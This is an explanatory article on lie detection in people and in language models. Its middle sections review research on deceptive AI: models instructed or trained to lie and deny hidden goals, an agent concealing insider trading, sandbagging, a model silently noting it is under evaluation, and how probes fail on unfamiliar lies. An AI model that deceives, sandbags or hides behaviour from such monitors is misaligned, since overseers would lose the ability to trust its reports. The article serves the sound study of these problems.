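# Can lie detectors built for AI work on people, and what would brain-based lie detection require?

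## What is a lie, and how is a lie detector scored?

Lie detection is the attempt to tell, from something observable about a speaker, whether the speaker believes what they are saying. For most of its history, people have judged other people by their demeanour, as a juror does when watching a witness. The polygraph added recordings of sweat, breathing and pulse, and researchers later began to look for signs of lying in brain scans. More recently, they have also studied lying in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers can often tell from a model's internal activity whether it is producing a statement that it represents as false. Their methods are simple, which raises the question of whether something similar would work on a human brain.

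Whether a lie detector works depends on which statements count as lies and what we mean by "accurate". A test that is right nine times in ten can be very useful or nearly worthless, depending on how many of the people who take it are lying.

### Lies, errors and misleading truths

Philosophers have no universally accepted definition of lying. According to *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely accepted one is that a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person, intending that person to believe it. Under this definition, even a true statement can be a lie if the speaker believes it to be false.

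An honest mistake is therefore not a lie. A politician who announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, is not lying even if the weapons do not exist. Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall* contains the opposite case. Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, thinks that his comrade Gris is hiding with cousins, but tells his captors that Gris is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, so Ibbieta has lied even though his statement is true.

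False memories count as honest mistakes. A witness who remembers something that never happened believes the story, so a perfect lie detector would clear that witness. In *Using Imaging to Identify Deceit* (2009), by Bizzi, Hyman and colleagues, the psychologist Elizabeth Phelps points out that the brain regions important to memory do not distinguish imagined memories from memories of real events. At best, then, a lie detector can establish what someone believes, which may differ from what happened.

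Deception is broader than lying. To deceive is to cause a false belief on purpose, and people can do that without saying anything false. In one standard example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. He has, but she also had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter. A detector that looks for a mismatch between what people say and what they believe would not flag Mary's answer, because she believes every word of it. People can also deceive by staying silent or by packing a suitcase for a holiday they do not intend to take.

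Unlike lying, deceiving also requires success. A girl who falsely tells a friend that she has no homework has lied even if the friend doesn't believe her, but she hasn't deceived anyone. Psychologists tend to use "deception" more loosely. According to *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013), a common definition in the field is any deliberate attempt, successful or not, to create a belief that the communicator considers untrue. Much of what psychologists publish as "deception" research is about lies in the narrower sense, including lies that failed.

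Philosophers disagree most about whether the definition of a lie should require an intention to deceive. Suppose a frightened witness gives false testimony at a gangster's trial, neither expecting nor wanting anyone to believe it. Many philosophers say the witness is still lying. Something similar happens whenever an experimenter tells a volunteer to say something false, since the experimenter already knows the truth.

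Researchers who study language models sometimes leave out the intention to deceive. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage and deception by such models, covers only "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes to be false, and sets aside deceptive intent and misleading truths. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to say in general whether a model believes something, so it uses substitutes for belief. One of them counts a model as believing a statement if the model predicts a body of training text well and could not have done so without absorbing that statement. This is less of a problem with people, because an experimenter can usually ask a cooperative volunteer beforehand what they believe.

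### What a detector measures

Every lie detector measures something other than the lie itself, and a person or program infers the lie from that measurement. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes the polygraph as a direct measure of bodily responses and an indirect indicator of truthfulness. Newer methods are also indirect, whether they use blood flow in the brain, the words in a transcript or the internals of a language model. The inference fails when the measurement changes for some other reason, as when a truthful person sweats for fear of a false accusation. Fear is a confound here because it can accompany lying but also occur without it.

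Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through blood oxygen. When a brain region becomes more active, more blood flows to it, and the extra supply of oxygen exceeds the extra demand. Haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood, disturbs a magnetic field only after it has given up its oxygen, so the scanner picks up a slightly stronger signal where fresh blood has arrived. Marcus Raichle, who explains the method in the volume by Bizzi and colleagues, warns that a single image from one person is noisy. Researchers usually average images across a group, which removes the individual differences that a lie detector needs.

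Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It tracks changes within thousandths of a second but shows only roughly where in the brain they arise.

A language model is a program trained on very large collections of writing to produce text piece by piece. While it processes a sentence, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Anyone with full access to the model can read all of them exactly.

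In each case the measurements are too numerous to interpret by eye, so researchers usually use a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories such as "lie" and "truth". They supply examples whose category they already know, and an automatic procedure adjusts the classifier until its answers fit. A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property, such as honesty, from a model's activations.

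A classifier can do well on its training examples without detecting lies. If one volunteer in a brain-scanning study moved more while lying, for example, the classifier may pick up the movement. Researchers therefore hold some examples back from training and report results only for those. If the classifier was trained on other statements by the same people, a good score shows only that it works on those people. To learn whether it would work on a stranger, researchers have to hold back every example from some of the people. Even then, the result applies only to strangers telling the same sort of lie in the same sort of setting.

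All of this requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which statements were lies, but sometimes people haven't even agreed on what the detector should detect. At US nuclear weapons laboratories, 85 of the first 2,000 employees in a polygraph screening programme gave suspicious readings, and examiners cleared them after they admitted to minor security infractions. If the target was espionage, all 85 were false alarms, yet some examiners seemed to count such cases as successes. The National Research Council found no clear and stable agreement on the target, so nobody could say how accurate the programme was.

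The Council also argued that confidence in a lie detector should rest on an understanding of why it works, as well as on a good record. People trust airport X-ray machines partly because the machines find weapons in trials, and partly because it is understood how different materials show up in an X-ray image. That understanding gives operators reason to expect the machines to reveal objects that nobody has yet tried to smuggle past them. Without a comparable theory, a lie detector with a good score offers less assurance that it will work on new people, in new situations or against deliberate attempts to defeat it.

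### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

A detector can fail by missing a lie or by flagging a truth, and the two rates may differ widely. Sensitivity is the share of lies the detector flags, and specificity is the share of truthful statements it clears. A detector that flags every statement has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, so neither figure means much alone.

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a lie. The National Research Council illustrates the effect of this choice with a hypothetical test of middling quality. At a balanced threshold, the test classifies 72.5% of deceptive people and 72.5% of truthful people correctly. A lower threshold raises the share of deceivers caught to 88%, but also flags half of the truthful people. A higher threshold flags only 12% of the truthful people, but misses half of the deceivers.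 The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which is a policy question.

To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUC ("area under the curve"). The curve plots sensitivity against the share of truths wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen truth. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 100%. The hypothetical test above has an AUC of 80%.

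The percentage of correct judgments is a poorer measure because it depends on the mix of lies and truths. Wright and colleagues note that a judge who tends to believe people will score well whenever most of the statements are true, even with no skill at detecting lies. If 10 people in 10,000 are lying, a "detector" that clears everybody is 99.9% accurate.

### Why the share of liars matters

The base rate is the share of liars, or of lies, among everything tested. In principle, sensitivity, specificity and AUC do not depend on it. But the person reading a test result wants to know how likely it is that a person flagged by the test is lying, and that depends heavily on the base rate.

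If a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is given to 10,000 people of whom 10 are liars, it flags 9 of the liars and 10% of the 9,990 truthful people, which is 999. Of the 1,008 people flagged, 9 are lying, or 0.9%. If half of the 10,000 people are liars, the same test flags 4,500 liars and 500 truthful people, so 90% of the people flagged are lying.

| | 10 liars in 10,000 | 5,000 liars in 10,000 |
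|---|---|---|
| Liars flagged | 9 | 4,500 |
| Liars missed | 1 | 500 |
| Truthful people flagged | 999 | 500 |
| Truthful people cleared | 8,991 | 4,500 |
| Share of those flagged who are lying | 0.9% | 90% |

The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If *b* is the base rate, the share of flagged people who are lying is

(sensitivity × *b*) ÷ [sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*)].

When *b* is small, the second term in the brackets is much larger than the first. Raising the sensitivity to 100% barely helps, because the test then flags all 10 liars along with the same 999 truthful people, and liars are still under 1% of those flagged. Only a higher specificity would raise that share much. At the original sensitivity, for even half of those flagged to be liars, the test could wrongly flag no more than 9 of the 9,990 truthful people, a specificity of about 99.9%.

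The National Research Council published a similar calculation for a test with an AUC of 90%, with the threshold set to catch 80% of deceivers. Among 10,000 government employees including 10 spies, the test would flag about 1,606 people, 8 of them spies. Among 10,000 criminal suspects of whom 5,000 were guilty, it would flag 4,800 people, of whom 4,000 would be guilty. When the Council varied the accuracy, the threshold and the base rate in turn, the base rate had by far the largest effect on the number of false alarms per deceiver caught.

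In a laboratory the experimenter usually sets the base rate of lying, often at one half, but outside the laboratory nobody knows what it is. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, also writing in the volume by Bizzi and colleagues, notes that most defendants who go to trial may well be guilty, and that a high base rate of lying would make a positive test result look convincing. But a criminal court has to presume that the defendant is innocent, so it cannot start by assuming a high base rate.

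### How well people do without help

Any lie detector has to beat unaided human judgment, which is a low benchmark. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special aids or training. On average, they judged 54% of statements correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths and just under 48% of the lies. The gap reflects a truth bias, a general tendency to believe what others say. If those rates held in the screening example above, unaided judges would flag about 5 of the 10 liars and nearly 3,900 truthful people.

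In a typical study, 41 judges each watched or heard 16 strangers speak for a little under a minute. The judges could not check facts or ask anyone who knew the speaker, so the 54% describes snap judgments of strangers, not what a detective can achieve over a week. Within those limits, the figure is stable. Average accuracy in individual groups of judges ranged from 31% to 73%, but Bond and DePaulo attribute nearly half of that variation to chance. Judges who saw silent video scored 50.5%, hardly better than guessing, so any useful evidence seems to have been mostly in the words and the voice.

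Experience does not seem to help much. In a later analysis, reported in the Science News article *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo looked at individuals instead of averages and found that experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones. The best individual score, about 75%, was no higher than the best score that guessing would have produced.

People did no better in a more recent study. In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) had 246 people judge eight short accounts of bad experiences, half of them invented. Participants recognised 59% of the true accounts and 38% of the invented ones, an average slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Their accuracy did not differ measurably between video, audio recordings and transcripts. Part of the problem is that liars show few reliable signs of lying. Bogaard and colleagues cite an earlier review of 158 supposed signs,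 nearly three quarters of which had no relation to lying. According to Wright and colleagues, this failure to find reliable signs in behaviour led researchers to look for them with EEG and fMRI.

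## How do lie detectors for language models work?

Some lie detectors for language models classify a model's internal activations while it produces a statement, and others use only its answers to further questions. The basic methods date from 2022 and 2023. More recent work has tested them on larger models and on kinds of lies missing from the detectors' training examples, with mixed results.

### Training a probe on labelled lies

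A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes each token in a series of steps called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand long, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A supervised probe is trained to find a boundary in that space that separates lies from honest statements.

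The first step is to collect statements of both kinds. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, took multiple-choice questions and had models argue either for the right answer or for a wrong one. They filtered out arguments that did not follow the instructions, then recorded the activations at the last token of each remaining argument. If *h* stands for one such recording, the probe is the formula

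*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*).

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*. The product *w*·*h* is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and *b* is a constant. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so *p* can serve as the probability that the statement is a lie. A computer adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for the lies and close to 0 for the honest statements. The researchers then test the probe on statements they held back from this training.

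Suppose *h* contains only two numbers. The first is 1 when the model is honest and 3 when it lies. The second is 1 for short statements and 3 for long ones, whether or not they are lies. If the training examples include lies and honest statements of both lengths, the fitted probe will give length no weight. It might have *w* = (2, 0) and *b* = −4. Its estimated probability that a statement is a lie is then σ(2 × 3 − 4) = σ(2), or 88%, for every lie and σ(2 × 1 − 4) = σ(−2), or 12%, for every honest statement.

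Now suppose all the lies in the training examples happened to be long and all the honest statements short. Both numbers would separate the examples equally well, so the fitted probe might weight them equally, with *w* = (1, 1) and *b* = −4. This probe does as well as the first on the training examples but is useless for short lies and long honest statements.

| Statement | *h* | Probe trained on mixed lengths | Probe trained on long lies and short truths |
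|---|---|---|---|
| Short, honest | (1, 1) | 12% | 12% |
| Long, honest | (1, 3) | 12% | 50% |
| Short lie | (3, 1) | 88% | 50% |
| Long lie | (3, 3) | 88% | 88% |

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction each statement's activations are. In this example, the first probe's direction tracks lying, while the second's tracks a mixture of lying and length. With thousands of activations, a probe can go wrong in many more ways, and a good score on more examples of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

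A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer of the model it reads. In the models that Boxo and colleagues studied, probes on early layers did little better than guessing. Accuracy peaked about two thirds of the way through the layers and then fell slightly.

Some newer probes are applied to a model's activations during its reply to a follow-up question, instead of during the suspect statement. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked models whether they had lied in their last message and trained a probe on the activations at the word "yes" or "no". *Telling FIBS* often uses a variant in which the researchers write the reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and subtract one probe score from the other to cancel out anything about the conversation that raises both equally.

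### Finding truth without labels

A supervised probe needs labeled examples, but people do not always know which of a model's statements are true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

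The researchers start with yes-or-no questions, such as whether cats are mammals, and write each one with the answer "Yes" (*x*+) and again with "No" (*x*−). They run both versions through the model and record the activations. The two recordings differ most obviously because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from those of each "Yes" version, then do the same for the "No" versions.

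A probe of the same form as before now gives each version a probability of being true. There are no labels to match, so the computer instead adjusts the weights to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible on average:

[*p*(*x*+) − (1 − *p*(*x*−))]² + min{*p*(*x*+), *p*(*x*−)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving both answers 50% every time, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. If the probe gives "Yes" 90% and "No" 10%, the loss is 0² + 0.1² = 0.01. If it gives both 50%, the loss is 0.25, and if it gives both 90%, the loss is 0.8² + 0.9² = 1.45.

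Most features of a text cannot produce a small loss. For example, both versions of the question about cats are about animals, so a probe that responded to the topic would give them the same probability, and its loss would never fall below 0.2. But truth changes between the two versions, and the true version is sometimes "Yes" and sometimes "No". A direction in the activations that behaves like this is therefore a candidate truth direction.

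The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both possibilities and reported the better score, which in effect uses one small piece of information from the correct answers. They also described a way to avoid this in principle.

The researchers tested contrast-consistent search on ten sets of questions, which included judging whether film reviews were positive and sorting news stories by topic. Averaged over five models, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a supervised probe. In a test closer to lying, the researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, apparently because it imitated the errors, but contrast-consistent search still recovered the right answer 83.8% of the time. The activations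 thus contained correct information that was missing from the output, which is the kind of mismatch a lie detector is meant to detect.

A year later, however, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that features other than truth can also make the loss small. For any division of the questions into two groups, even one made by tossing a coin, a probe that gives "Yes" 100% and "No" 0% in one group, and the reverse in the other, has a loss of zero. The loss alone therefore cannot distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks any other division of the questions.

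Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether the method finds such probes in practice, since the proof shows only that they are possible. They had a model called Chinchilla classify film reviews, with either "Banana" or "Shed" added to each text at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of them separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly instead. In a more realistic version, the text mentioned the opinion of an expert named Alice, and the probes learned to predict what Alice thought of the film.

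Farquhar and colleagues concluded that label-free methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. Sometimes that feature is truth, which would explain the earlier successes. But a text may contain many people's opinions, and the researchers expect future label-free methods to have trouble distinguishing what a model itself represents as true from what it represents a character as believing.

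### Asking unrelated questions

Someone who uses a model through a company's website cannot read its activations. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, built a detector that needs only the model's answers. They expected a model that has just lied to respond differently to later questions, even ones unrelated to the lie.

In one example, a model says that the Eiffel Tower is in London. The detector then asks it 48 fixed yes-or-no questions. Of these, 24 concern lying, such as whether it is ever wrong to lie, and 10 are factual. The other 14 have no clear answer, such as "Knowing that morning breeze is purple, are swift idea quakes green?" After each question, the researchers reset the conversation to the point just after the suspected lie, so that the model answers every question as if it were the first. They turn the answers into a list of 48 ones and zeros,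 which replaces *h* in the formula for a probe.

The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly under ordinary conditions, so that honest mistakes wouldn't count as lies. They trained the detector on one kind of lie: false answers that GPT-3.5 gave to factual questions because it was instructed to. Without further training, the detector also caught lies by other models, including some that the researchers had trained to lie. It worked to some extent on flattering agreement with a user's mistakes and on lies told in the role of a salesperson. Cooney and colleagues report an AUC of 76% for lies told in pursuit of a goal, like the salesperson's.

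Pacchiardi and colleagues did not fully understand why the detector generalized so well. It could not have depended on the model admitting its lies, since GPT-3.5 maintained them in more than 80% of cases when asked about them. The detector also worked well when it used just one of the three kinds of question, even the kind without a clear answer. Lying seems to have changed the model's answers generally, including its answers to nonsensical questions.

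### Changing a model's honesty

The methods described so far only observe the model. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering, in which researchers also use what they find to change the model's behaviour. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) describes this approach as treating properties such as honesty and emotion as directions in the model's activations that researchers can both read and alter.

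To make a model more honest, researchers add a multiple of the honesty direction to its activations while it runs. They replace the activations *h* with *h* + *av*, where *v* is the direction and *a* sets how much of it to add, and the model continues computing from the new values. In the two-number example above, adding (−2, 0) would move a short lie from (3, 1) to (1, 1), where the short honest statements are.

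Pushing the activations along a probe's direction is also a good way to test the probe, which may respond to something that accompanies lying but has no influence on what the model says next. If the push makes the model more or less honest, the direction probably has something to do with how the model produces lies. Many probe studies do not include this check, and Yoo and Skapars list its absence as a limitation of their study.

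### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar lies

Probes work much better on larger models. Boxo and colleagues tested six models with between 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On the smallest, their probes did no better than guessing. On ordinary models with 7 billion or more, they were right roughly 70% to 80% of the time. Accuracy rose above 90% on a reasoning model, one trained to write out its thinking before it answers, but only one of the larger models they tested was a reasoning model.

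The larger models were also better at following instructions to deceive. Independent software rated 66.5% of the smallest ordinary model's attempts at deception as deceptive, compared with 79.2% of the largest's. The probes may therefore have improved partly because the larger models gave clearer examples of deception. The researchers also acknowledge that a model that argues for a wrong answer on request may not be deceiving anyone in the usual sense.

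Boxo and colleagues also tried to count the directions that carry information about deception. They trained a probe, erased its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until the probes did no better than chance. This took about 20 rounds for a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 for two of the larger models. These models therefore have no single "lying direction" that every probe must find. Some of the directions may reflect the style of an argument for a wrong answer more than deception.

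With so many directions available, training can easily produce a probe that works only for the lies it was trained on. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on lies that an 8-billion-parameter model told while playing a role, then tried it on three other kinds of deception. In the first two, the model acts as a stock trader who has used inside information. It hides this in a report in one case and denies it when asked in the other. In the third, called sandbagging, the model deliberately does badly on a test.

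The probe's AUC was 87% for the denials, 71% for the reports and only 61% for sandbagging. Probes trained on these new kinds of deception scored 94% and 95% for the two trading cases and 87% for sandbagging. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect the deception, but training on role-play lies had given the original probe the wrong direction.

Yoo and Skapars found a better direction. They broke the role-play activations into 100 components, the directions along which the activations varied most, and searched for the few that transferred best. A probe that used only 8 to 15 of these components performed almost as well as the probes trained on the new deceptions. But the search needed labelled examples of those deceptions, which a real user might not have. The researchers then asked a language model to describe each component and guess which ones would transfer.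 This raised the AUC from 71% to 88% for the trading reports, but only from 61% to 66% for sandbagging.

Cooney and colleagues compared lies a model tells because its instructions call for them with lies it has been trained to tell. For the first kind, they used trivia questions and 31 models of 2 billion to a trillion parameters. All the detectors they tried tended to do better on more capable models.

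For the second kind, the researchers retrained two models to behave in certain ways and deny it. In one case, the model treats its user as a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it uses the feminine forms, but if the user asks whether it knows their gender, it answers no. The researchers made 13 such versions of the two models and used their written reasoning as evidence that the denials were lies.

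The table gives median results for three detectors on both kinds of lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing would score 50%. The standard probe follows a 2025 design by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUC, instructed lies | AUC, trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
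| Standard probe | 85% | 52% | 91% | 75% |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% | 87% | 75% |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 93% | 62% |

The standard probe still had an AUC of 75% on the trained-in lies, so it tended to score them higher than honest answers. But its balanced accuracy was close to guessing because the researchers had set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary, harmless replies, which did not suit the new material. An earlier result also changed because of a threshold problem. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported catching at least 96% of lies at a 1% false alarm rate, but the figure fell to 73.2% after Cooney and colleagues found and corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold.

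To test whether training had caused the detectors' poor results, Cooney and colleagues gave ordinary models written instructions to keep the same secret about the user's gender. The "did you lie?" probe did well on these models, with a balanced accuracy of 85%, which suggests that training had made the lies harder for it to detect. The other two detectors still did badly, so their difficulty came more from the type of lie than from whether the model had been trained or instructed to tell it.

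A fourth detector, a separate language model that read the written reasoning, reached 82% on the trained-in lies. But this detector had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies in which the reasoning revealed the truth. They concluded that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

*Telling FIBS*, published four months later, reports better results on some of the same models. The researchers trained its probes on 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups, which differ in subject and in the kind of falsehood. Many transcripts begin with a true or false answer, followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "Yes" or "No". All four combinations occur, so a probe has to detect whether the reply fits the answer and cannot succeed just by recognising wrong answers or favouring one reply. The researchers also matched the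 lengths of lies and honest replies.

In nearly all the training examples, the transcript or common knowledge shows whether the final reply is false. The harder tests used lies that nobody could identify from the visible text. One set came from Chinese models answering politically sensitive questions, which the same model sometimes answers falsely and sometimes truthfully. The probes' AUC on this set was at least 98% for every model except the smallest. Another test used eight models, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, that were trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probes had to distinguish false denials of the real goal from honest denials of a goal the model did not have. For five of the eight models, the AUC was between 90% and 99.7%.

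The probes' AUC was lower on the two models with a secret about the user's gender, at 81% and 83%, and lowest on a model trained to do badly at mathematics, at 63%. The paper argues that this model may not have represented itself as having the goal when it denied having it, in which case the denial was not a lie. When the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, the AUC rose to 93%.

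These results suggest that varied training examples help a lot, although the probes in *Telling FIBS* were also more elaborate and used several layers at once. It is less clear how much the activations helped in the hidden-goal test. A much simpler measure is how likely the model was to admit, rather than deny, that it had answered untruthfully. Its median AUC across the eight models was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe.

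When lies are rare, even the most successful hidden-goal probe could flag more honest statements than lies. It caught 94% of false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest denials. At those rates, if 10 of 10,000 statements were lies, it would flag about 9 lies and 200 honest statements.

A newer approach translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together at Anthropic, which makes Claude. One turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other is trained to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked them in other ways. In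 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented itself as being under evaluation but did not say so.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained why Anthropic considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that read activations. More capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who see only the answers and the written reasoning may miss more problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

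### What the detectors depend on

All methods that read activations depend on exact measurements, without the noise and delay of a brain scan. The probes in *Telling FIBS* read six layers, spread from about a third of the way through the model to near the end.

Researchers can also repeat an experiment as often as they like under identical conditions. The unrelated-questions method returns the model to the same point 48 times, each time with no memory of the previous attempts. *Telling FIBS* asked a model each exam question ten times to establish which answer it represented as correct, and kept only the questions for which all ten answers agreed. The researchers then added a misleading hint and asked up to 16 more times to get both an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question.

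Supervised probes also need many labelled lies, which researchers can produce easily by telling a model to lie or by writing the false statement for it. Researchers usually have to train a new probe for each model. Cooney and colleagues did so even for models that differed only in the secret they had been trained to keep. The unrelated-questions detector is an exception. It uses a model's answers instead of its activations, so researchers could apply the detector built for GPT-3.5 to other models unchanged.

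Finally, researchers can add a direction to the model's activations to see whether its honesty changes. They can also retrain the model to hide information they chose, which gives them lies to test a detector on.

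## Can a language model detect lies in what people say?

The detectors described so far examine the system that is lying. When a person lies, a language model can use only the person's words, or at most a recording. Researchers have asked models to judge whether people were lying, trained them on labelled examples, and recorded their activations while they read a transcript. Those activations come from the model rather than the liar, so they can contain only what the model infers from the text.

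### Asking a model for a verdict

*The (In)Efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 experiments in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people. The model played more than 19,000 participants with assigned identities. Each participant received a video or audio recording, decided whether the speaker was lying and gave a reason (Higley, 2025, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*). The researchers varied the setting, the length of the recording, the background information, the share of liars and the model's assigned identity.

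The model was most accurate, at just under 58%, when speakers described their feelings about friends, and it classified 72% of those statements as true. When people faced questions about cheating, its bias reversed, and it classified more than three quarters of them as liars. In one experiment it correctly classified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths, an average of 53%.

A bias towards seeing lies reduces accuracy most when few people are lying. Human judges are right more than 70% of the time on one set of interviews. With a realistic share of liars, the model's accuracy on these interviews was 15.9%. Telling it to judge as an FBI agent or as an undergraduate made no meaningful difference.

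Other models are instead biased toward calling statements true. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, language models called 67% to 99% of statements true, while people called 59% to 64% true. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) reports that reasoning models have less of this bias than other models, but more than people.

Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested whether psychological theories would help language models detect lies. They gave 700 statements, about half of them lies, to four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each model judged every statement under each of seven theories. The verifiability approach, for example, predicts that honest people offer checkable details and that liars avoid them. Levine's truth-default theory holds that most communication is honest and that listeners assume it is.

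Across 39,200 judgments, the models were right 54.6% of the time, almost exactly the average for unaided people. The choice of theory had little effect on average accuracy, which ranged from 51% to 59%, but it greatly changed the share of statements the models judged true, from 32% under the verifiability approach to 88% under truth-default theory. Letting the models look up passages from the theorists' publications did not improve their accuracy either.

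### Training a model on human lies

Researchers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on statements labelled true or false. Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023), in *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, fine-tuned FLAN-T5, a small open model from Google. They used 2,500 opinions on subjects such as abortion, 5,506 accounts of personal experiences and 1,640 descriptions of plans. About half of each set was false.

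The table compares the larger of their two versions of FLAN-T5 with a simple classifier that counts words and ignores word order. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Statements tested | Word counts, trained on the same kind | FLAN-T5, trained on the same kind | FLAN-T5, trained on the other two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 76.2% | 82.6% | 49.4% |
| Memories | 57.6% | 80.6% | 54.2% |
| Plans | 67.1% | 71.5% | 55.7% |

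FLAN-T5 detected lies well in the kinds of statement it was trained on, but did little or no better than guessing on a new kind. When the researchers trained it on all three kinds together, its accuracy was 79.3%, so a single model could learn to handle all of them as long as it had examples of each.

The signs of lying differed between the three sets, and some reversed. True opinions averaged 67 words and false ones 51, but true plans averaged 47 words and false ones 54. A model that learned from the opinion set to associate short statements with lying would go wrong on the plans. Concrete words were more common in true plans than in false ones, but the opposite was true of opinions. Loconte and colleagues concluded that there were no universal rules for the model to learn.

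Larger collections of studies show a similar pattern. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 3,653 text classifiers and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% for an equal mix of lies and truths. Methods in which trained people score a statement for signs of truthfulness reach about 70%. Large language models, which researchers had mostly just prompted for an answer, were about one percentage point less accurate than simple statistical classifiers, while smaller language models, usually fine-tuned, were 3.5 points more accurate than those classifiers. The review covers studies found up to March 2025, so its results may not apply to the newest models.

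The 74.4% figure probably overstates how well the models would work in practice. Researchers had tested only 24% of the models on a separate dataset, and only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth could be fully verified. The review also warns about the most frequently reused datasets, which consist of hotel reviews. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers, so a classifier can succeed by recognising where a review came from.

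*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned several models on these reviews and on the Miami University Deception Detection Database, in which the same people tell both truths and lies. Its best result was 92% on the hotel reviews but only 68% on the Miami statements. GPT-4o, given a few labelled examples but no fine-tuning, scored 56% on the Miami statements.

Ordinary lies may be even harder to detect because people mix them with the truth. In *Examining embedded lies through computational text analysis*, Loconte and Kleinberg (2025) found that a typical deceptive statement was two thirds true and differed very little in its language from an honest one.

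### How a detector changes accusations

In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) asked people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, with a £2 bonus if a reader believed the false one. They trained BERT, an older Google language model, on 1,536 of these statements. It classified 66.9% correctly, flagging 81% of the false statements as lies but also 47% of the true ones. If 10% of statements were lies, only 16% of the statements it flagged would be lies.

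The researchers next recruited 2,040 judges, who each read one statement and earned 50p for a correct verdict. The judges knew that half of the statements were false and that an accusation could cost the writer money. Without the detector, they accused only 19% of the writers and were right 46% of the time.

When the researchers showed the detector's verdict to every judge in a group, the accusation rate rose to 30%, but judges accused only 40% of the writers whose statements the detector flagged as lies. In another group, judges could buy the verdict for 5p, and about a third did. These buyers accused 58% of writers overall and 85% of those flagged.

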